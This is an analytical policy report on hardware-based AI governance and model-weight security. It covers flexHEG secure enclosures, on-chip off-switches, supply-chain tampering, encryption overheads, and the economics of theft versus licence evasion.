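Researchers working on flexHEG became less confident in under a year that secure enclosures could resist state attackers. The memo called it essential that no technically viable bypass exist, but this was a requirement for a future device, not a finding. In the interim report later in August 2024, Petrie and colleagues judged the best enclosures very difficult to defeat and said it was unclear whether a nation-state could do it. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still thought them very difficult to defeat but concluded that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". The researchers could not estimate the cost of compromising each additional device in either report.

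Petrie and Aarne relied on much the same literature as the interim report, and no newly published successful attack explains the change, so it looks like a more cautious reading of the same evidence. They noted that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and that governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge.

They therefore recommended starting with a tamper-evident enclosure and leaving one that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise argues that governance should require tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard suits a treaty with inspectors, but it cannot replace the memo's requirement if a state expels the inspectors.

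### Off-switches spread across the chip

A single guarantee processor gives the attacker only one target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the accelerator itself, each controlling a simple but essential function such as addition or data routing.

Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, which returns a licence signed for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops performing its function. Because the block stores only a public key, it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

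Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to bypass most or all of the blocks without breaking the logic they control. A voltage disturbance that disrupts the check in one block would probably not disrupt thousands of checks that run at random times. Editing the circuits would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and the features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

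Redundant blocks do not protect against a mistake they all share, or against theft of the signing key. Petrie therefore proposes several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography, including one that uses no cryptography, and different signing keys for different batches of chips. The main attacker he considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary, though Petrie lists enclosures as an additional defence.

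The design has not been built. It would need leading chip designers to cooperate and would complicate chip layout, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work. The blocks must also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain their licences, which may worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks.

### Tampering before the enclosure closes

An enclosure protects whatever is inside it, including a backdoor that someone added earlier. The memo left the security of the assembly chain out of scope. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey attacks from chip design through manufacturing. They find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommend layers of checks, strictest for the most critical chips, with neutral verifiers to examine what manufacturers will not publish. Caleb Withers also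 co-wrote the CNAS report. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers could also plant backdoors in cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

The flexHEG paper proposes publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This sampling works well against a backdoor in every chip but badly against one in only a few, which may be all that a thief needs. The paper also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer, although this may make it easier for one corrupt processor to sabotage the accelerator.

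### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

Most of these designs would need NVIDIA's help, but the company rejects built-in disabling controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber Jr. writes for NVIDIA that a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and would help hackers. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while preserving government access through a backdoor. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its backdoor damaged users' trust. Reber accepts remote controls only as optional software that the user manages.

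The flexHEG proposal reflects some of these worries. Besides the quorum for rule changes and the possible baseline ruleset, it includes an open-source design, so that owners could compile the firmware themselves. The device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review.

These safeguards largely answer the charge of secret control by one government, but they do less about the danger of a single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys for his off-switches would permanently disable the chips, and that one who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. He proposes dispersed backups and shared control of the keys, which lower the risk but do not remove it. Reber also objects to any hardware control that the owner cannot switch off, which would include any mechanism meant to bind the owner.

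### Timetables and prototypes

CNAS forecast that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years, which means it would arrive between mid-2025 and January 2028 if firms had started when the report came out. Ansari notes that CNAS allowed another four years for the mechanisms to spread widely enough, which extends the range to 2032.

The memo was more optimistic, expecting that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which they did not intend to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype monitored an accelerator by measuring its power use at high resolution. A team in PL Network's directory says it has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere,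 but gives no test results. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG and embedded off-switches as plausible but without working prototypes. The demonstrations may meet a loose reading of the memo's forecast, but nobody has publicly shown the device it described, which would resist even highly sophisticated tampering.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs deployed at scale by 2027, in time to go into the data centres then under construction, but by their own estimates this would be difficult. They allowed one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure and two to four for a full system, if it proved easy to add to existing hardware. Building the mechanism into new accelerators and waiting for them to replace old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so late 2028 at the earliest even if a manufacturer had started immediately. With 2027 only weeks away, large-scale deployment that year looks very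 unlikely.

More organizations are now working on the problem. Flashbots, which develops blockchain infrastructure, has started a public effort to build TEEs that withstand physical and supply-chain attacks. Another company, TamperSec, is working to protect AI hardware from physical tampering. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect models even under physical attack, so buyers may soon demand such products. As of December 2026, however, no one appears to have published red-team results for a complete enclosure around a modern AI accelerator.

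## What tamper resistance can do against theft of model weights

A developer cannot recall its model's weights once somebody has copied them, so AI companies have reason to want tamper-resistant chips even if no regulator asks for them.

### How the weights stay encrypted

On an ordinary server, anyone with enough access can copy the weights in readable form. In the flexHEG design, the weights are readable only inside the secure enclosure. The guarantee processor can refuse to let them out unless it has encrypted them for approved recipients. The developer might approve every flexHEG chip, or only one customer's chips. The receiving chips can also be required to keep the model's safeguards on and never pass on the weights unencrypted.

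Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of devices would set up encrypted links:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up its recipients' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware for outgoing data.
4. It encrypts that session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
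5. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys and use it to decrypt what arrives.

Public-key cryptography is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange session keys. A faster method then encrypts the weights themselves.

Encrypting model weights protects them only if the chips' private keys stay secret. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed storing secret keys in protected, battery-powered registers, as the best certified cryptographic processors do, and deleting them if sensors detect tampering. A thief who then gets through the enclosure cannot use the chip to decrypt the weights. The developer loses little, because it can send the encrypted weights to another chip. A false alarm also does less damage than it would with antifuses or nanothermite, since the accelerator survives and needs only new keys.

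The interim report says that restricting a model to specific flexHEG chips would make it "radically more difficult to steal". That is plausible if the thief copies files or taps cables, because both would yield only encrypted data. But Petrie and colleagues did not estimate how much harder theft would become, and the claim holds only while nobody can get the keys or the weights out of an enclosure. The report also says that making extraction costly for each device would be enough against some threats, but that against others it would be better to prevent extraction "even once".

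### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its traffic. The standard cipher AES-256 applies about 14 rounds of roughly four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, so the share needed is

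share = bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3 TB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. The 2024 estimate for NVLink was also about 3%, although it assumed 60 operations per byte and left out the check for alterations.

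The computing overhead depends on what the enclosure contains. FlexHEG puts the accelerator's memory inside, which avoids the 11% overhead. An enclosure around a whole rack would also contain the NVLink connections. NVIDIA has in any case encrypted traffic between GPUs since its Blackwell generation, so computing overhead does not look like the main obstacle.

Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding scheme that checks only a random sample of the traffic for alterations, but it leaves the data readable and so doesn't protect against theft. Some network switches combine data from several chips in transit, which requires decrypting it. Each of these switches would also have to become a flexHEG device, with its own enclosure to defend.

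### One device against thousands

The number of devices an attacker has to compromise depends on what they want to do. Aarne and Petrie expect that an attacker would need to compromise many chips to get around rules on AI development, but only a few to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning, at least on a small scale. Extracting a powerful model from the flexHEG system "may only require compromising one device".

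Suppose each break costs $100,000. A company that wants to free 10,000 chips from an operating licence would have to spend $1 billion, and might well decide against it. A thief who needs only one chip to steal model weights would spend $100,000. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, each frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its efforts, so the theft would be cheap by comparison even if the break cost $10 million.

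A real attack would also have a fixed cost, *F*, for the research needed to break the first device. If each break then costs *c*, breaking *n* devices costs *F* + *nc*. Someone evading a licence has to worry about *c*, because *n* is large. A thief may need to break only one device, so most of the protection has to come from *F*. Rohlf's proposal that the cost should grow with the number of chips therefore does little against theft. *F* is also hard to keep high for long, because later researchers can build on published attacks and make them much cheaper, as TEE.fail showed.

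The same imbalance appears if the tamper response is imperfect. Suppose it erases the keys and disables the chip in nine attacks out of ten. Someone trying to free 10,000 chips would lose about 9,000 of them, but a thief who attacked ten devices would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one with its keys intact, if the attempts were independent.

Inspections are also much less likely to catch one altered chip than many. Suppose, again as an illustration, that inspectors examine 60 chips chosen at random from 10,000 and always recognise an altered one. If the owner has altered 500 chips, or 5%, the chance that the inspectors miss them all is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. If someone has altered a single chip, the inspectors have only a 0.6% chance of finding it. They would have to examine 9,500 chips to raise that to 95%, and finding the chip would not recover any weights already stolen.

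Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished flexHEG devices, perhaps one in every 1,000, before they reach customers. This would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of selecting a lone compromised device. They also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, which is more useful against theft because an attacker who had planted one compromised device could not choose whose data centre it went to.

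A thief who reads one chip's memory may get only a slice of a large model. DeepSeek V3, which Petrie and Aarne describe, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up about 671 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. But a thief who extracts a key that decrypts the stored file gets the whole model. Developers could encrypt each slice only for the chip that will hold it, though this would mean more work whenever a chip fails.

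Petrie and Aarne discuss the general problem under the heading "How Secure is Secure Enough?", and their standard is still that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors. To meet it, they would combine technical protection with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that impromptu inspections made secret violations harder although verification was imperfect. The precedent is weak, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

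The standard is reasonable for a treaty, where a cheating state has to hide a large operation for years. It suits theft less well, because a thief may have to stay hidden only briefly, and deterring most actors is not enough if a state that wants the model is undeterred.

### In the developer's own data centre

A thief would have less time with the chip than an owner, so the comparison so far is unfair to the defender in that respect. A developer that guards its own data centre decides who enters, watches the cameras and wants the alarms to work. The thief has to bring in equipment, use it unnoticed and get away with the data. If the attack needs a laboratory, the thief has to remove the device, which then stops sending its regular "all OK" signal, and the developer can stop sending weights to it. A regulator has none of these advantages when its adversary owns the data centre.

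An enclosure that takes an hour to defeat could therefore be very useful in a guarded hall but almost useless in a building the attacker owns. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues expect that early systems may have minimal physical security, or rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. If the sensors detected unauthorised access, the system could wipe its memory and perhaps the code it needs to start up. These measures would be a stopgap for verifying a treaty, but they might be most of what a developer needs against theft by outsiders.

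The developer can also choose a design more easily because it does not have to convince rival states that the hardware has no backdoors. It still has to worry about backdoors that a thief could use.

Guards help less against fast attacks by authorized people. A technician could plausibly have time for an attack as quick as TEE.fail during a repair. The enclosure is most useful against these attacks, because it can protect the weights from people the guards have let in.

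### On other parties' hardware

Many developers also run models in other companies' data centres, and some may want to run them abroad or on a customer's premises. Someone else then controls physical access. If that party is trustworthy, the developer relies on its guards as well as the hardware. If not, the developer is in much the same position as a regulator, except that one successful break may be enough to steal the weights.

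Petrie and colleagues nevertheless see this as one of the main uses of flexHEGs, and call it controlled deployment. A model would run only on approved devices, with its safeguards in place, and users could access it privately but not extract it. In the most ambitious version, a leading developer's model would run on devices that another state controls. The developer would keep the weights secret, and the state would have access that nobody could revoke, which might ease its fears of falling behind.

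This version needs the strongest enclosure, because the holder is a state that can work on the hardware for as long as it likes and may need to break only one device. Petrie and Aarne judged that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. If they are right, a developer that sent its weights to another state in this way should expect that state to extract them if it tried hard enough. Controlled deployment looks more realistic with commercial customers, who have fewer resources and could face lawsuits if caught.

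*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about existing technology. It argues that TEEs and related tools already provide, or nearly provide, several of the functions that governance needs. One example is DistilLock, which runs a company's model in an enclave on the user's own device. The user can train another model on its answers but cannot see the weights. The paper also notes that most confidential computing still runs on CPUs, which limits its practical use. In addition, the user of a system like DistilLock has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires. TEE.fail targeted server processors, so it does not show that DistilLock is broken, but it is a reason to doubt that current TEEs can keep weights from a determined owner of the hardware.

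### Theft without opening the enclosure

The accelerator can use the weights only if they are readable inside the enclosure. As with the IBM 4758, even a strong casing would not protect against flaws in the software inside. A flaw that made the guarantee processor send out the weights would not trigger any sensor, and an attacker might exploit it remotely and on every device with the same firmware. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that an extra processor gives attackers another target, and that this one is especially worrying because of its extensive access to the accelerator. They wanted the processor to be as simple as possible and its firmware to be thoroughly tested.

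Small mistakes in the encryption can be just as damaging. AES-GCM, the method Petrie and Aarne propose, needs a different number each time it encrypts data with the same key. If a device reuses a number with that key, an attacker may be able to work out secret information and defeat the protection.

Tamper resistance would help against some insiders more than others. Petrie and colleagues argue that encryption could significantly reduce the insider threat, which seems right for an engineer who can copy files but has no key, but less convincing for staff who approve new devices or sign the firmware. One of them could add an outside chip to the approved list, and the system would then encrypt the weights for that chip and deliver them as designed. Requiring several people to approve each change, as flexHEG does for updates, would make this harder, but no enclosure can detect whether an authorised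 person is acting honestly. An enclosure also cannot prevent distillation, in which someone trains a copy of the model on its answers, because those answers are supposed to leave the device.

The session keys create another weakness. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each device encrypts everything it sends with one key and shares that key with all its recipients. A thief who breaks into one device gets the keys of every device that sends data to it, and by tapping the network can also read what those devices send to other recipients. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their traffic with their private keys, which makes messages harder to forge but does not stop a thief from reading them.

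A separate key for each pair of devices would limit the damage, but it would require more keys and more encryption. In a rack of 72 GPUs that all send data to one another, the number of keys would rise from 72 to 5,112, counting each direction separately. A GPU that sent the same data to all the others would have to encrypt it 71 times instead of once, so the 3% estimate for NVLink would no longer hold.

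### Who wants this protection and who will pay for it

Security specialists rate hardware protection highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most for AI security. Several of the lead authors work at RAND, an American research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security. The experts ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth. They ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module", a specialised hardware device to protect weights against theft or misuse, eighth.

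The ranking shows what these experts want, not what existing hardware can do. Gekker and colleagues write of implementing confidential computing but of designing and building the weight module, which suggests that they think the module still needs to be developed. Neither is among the six priorities the experts considered most cost-effective, which include a library of security resources and specifications for expert attacks on AI systems. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, which fits the doubts about whether hardware alone can stop a state.

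AI companies have moved furthest on confidential computing. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Anthropic has published a technical approach to running models confidentially, which also covers the privacy of users' prompts. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a service that runs a language model inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, and lets outsiders check which versions of the model and software it has approved. The paper concludes that running models this way is becoming operationally feasible, but this does not establish that the services resist physical attack. TDX is one of the TEEs that TEE.fail broke, so a developer who uses it to hide weights from a cloud provider still depends on that provider to be honest and to guard its hardware.

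The flexHEG researchers hope that this commercial interest will help pay for their project. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that demand for model security and US export controls could drive development of the key components in the coming years. They pointed out that such demand had already produced confidential computing, and that Amazon was working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. Governments could later require the resulting designs for sensitive uses, and eventually adapt them for international agreements.

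One of these two forces, export rules, has weakened since. The rules they had in mind were the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required some foreign data centres to protect weights even from rogue employees with physical access. The US Department of Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

Commercial customers may also pay for encryption and attestation long before they pay for strong enclosures. Aarne and Petrie write that existing commercial designs tend to fall short because their makers cut back on security testing to release chips quickly, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result. They suggest that governments and philanthropists fund open-source designs instead. Petrie and colleagues write that governments could create demand by including tamper protection in their purchasing rules and data-centre standards. However, they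 found no existing tamper-protection standard that suited AI chips. The SL5 standard may begin to fill that gap.

A developer has limited reason to pay for an enclosure that could hold off a state for months if it runs its models only in buildings it guards. It has a much stronger reason if it wants to sell its best models to customers who insist on running them on their own premises, so demand for serious tamper resistance will probably depend on how large that market becomes.
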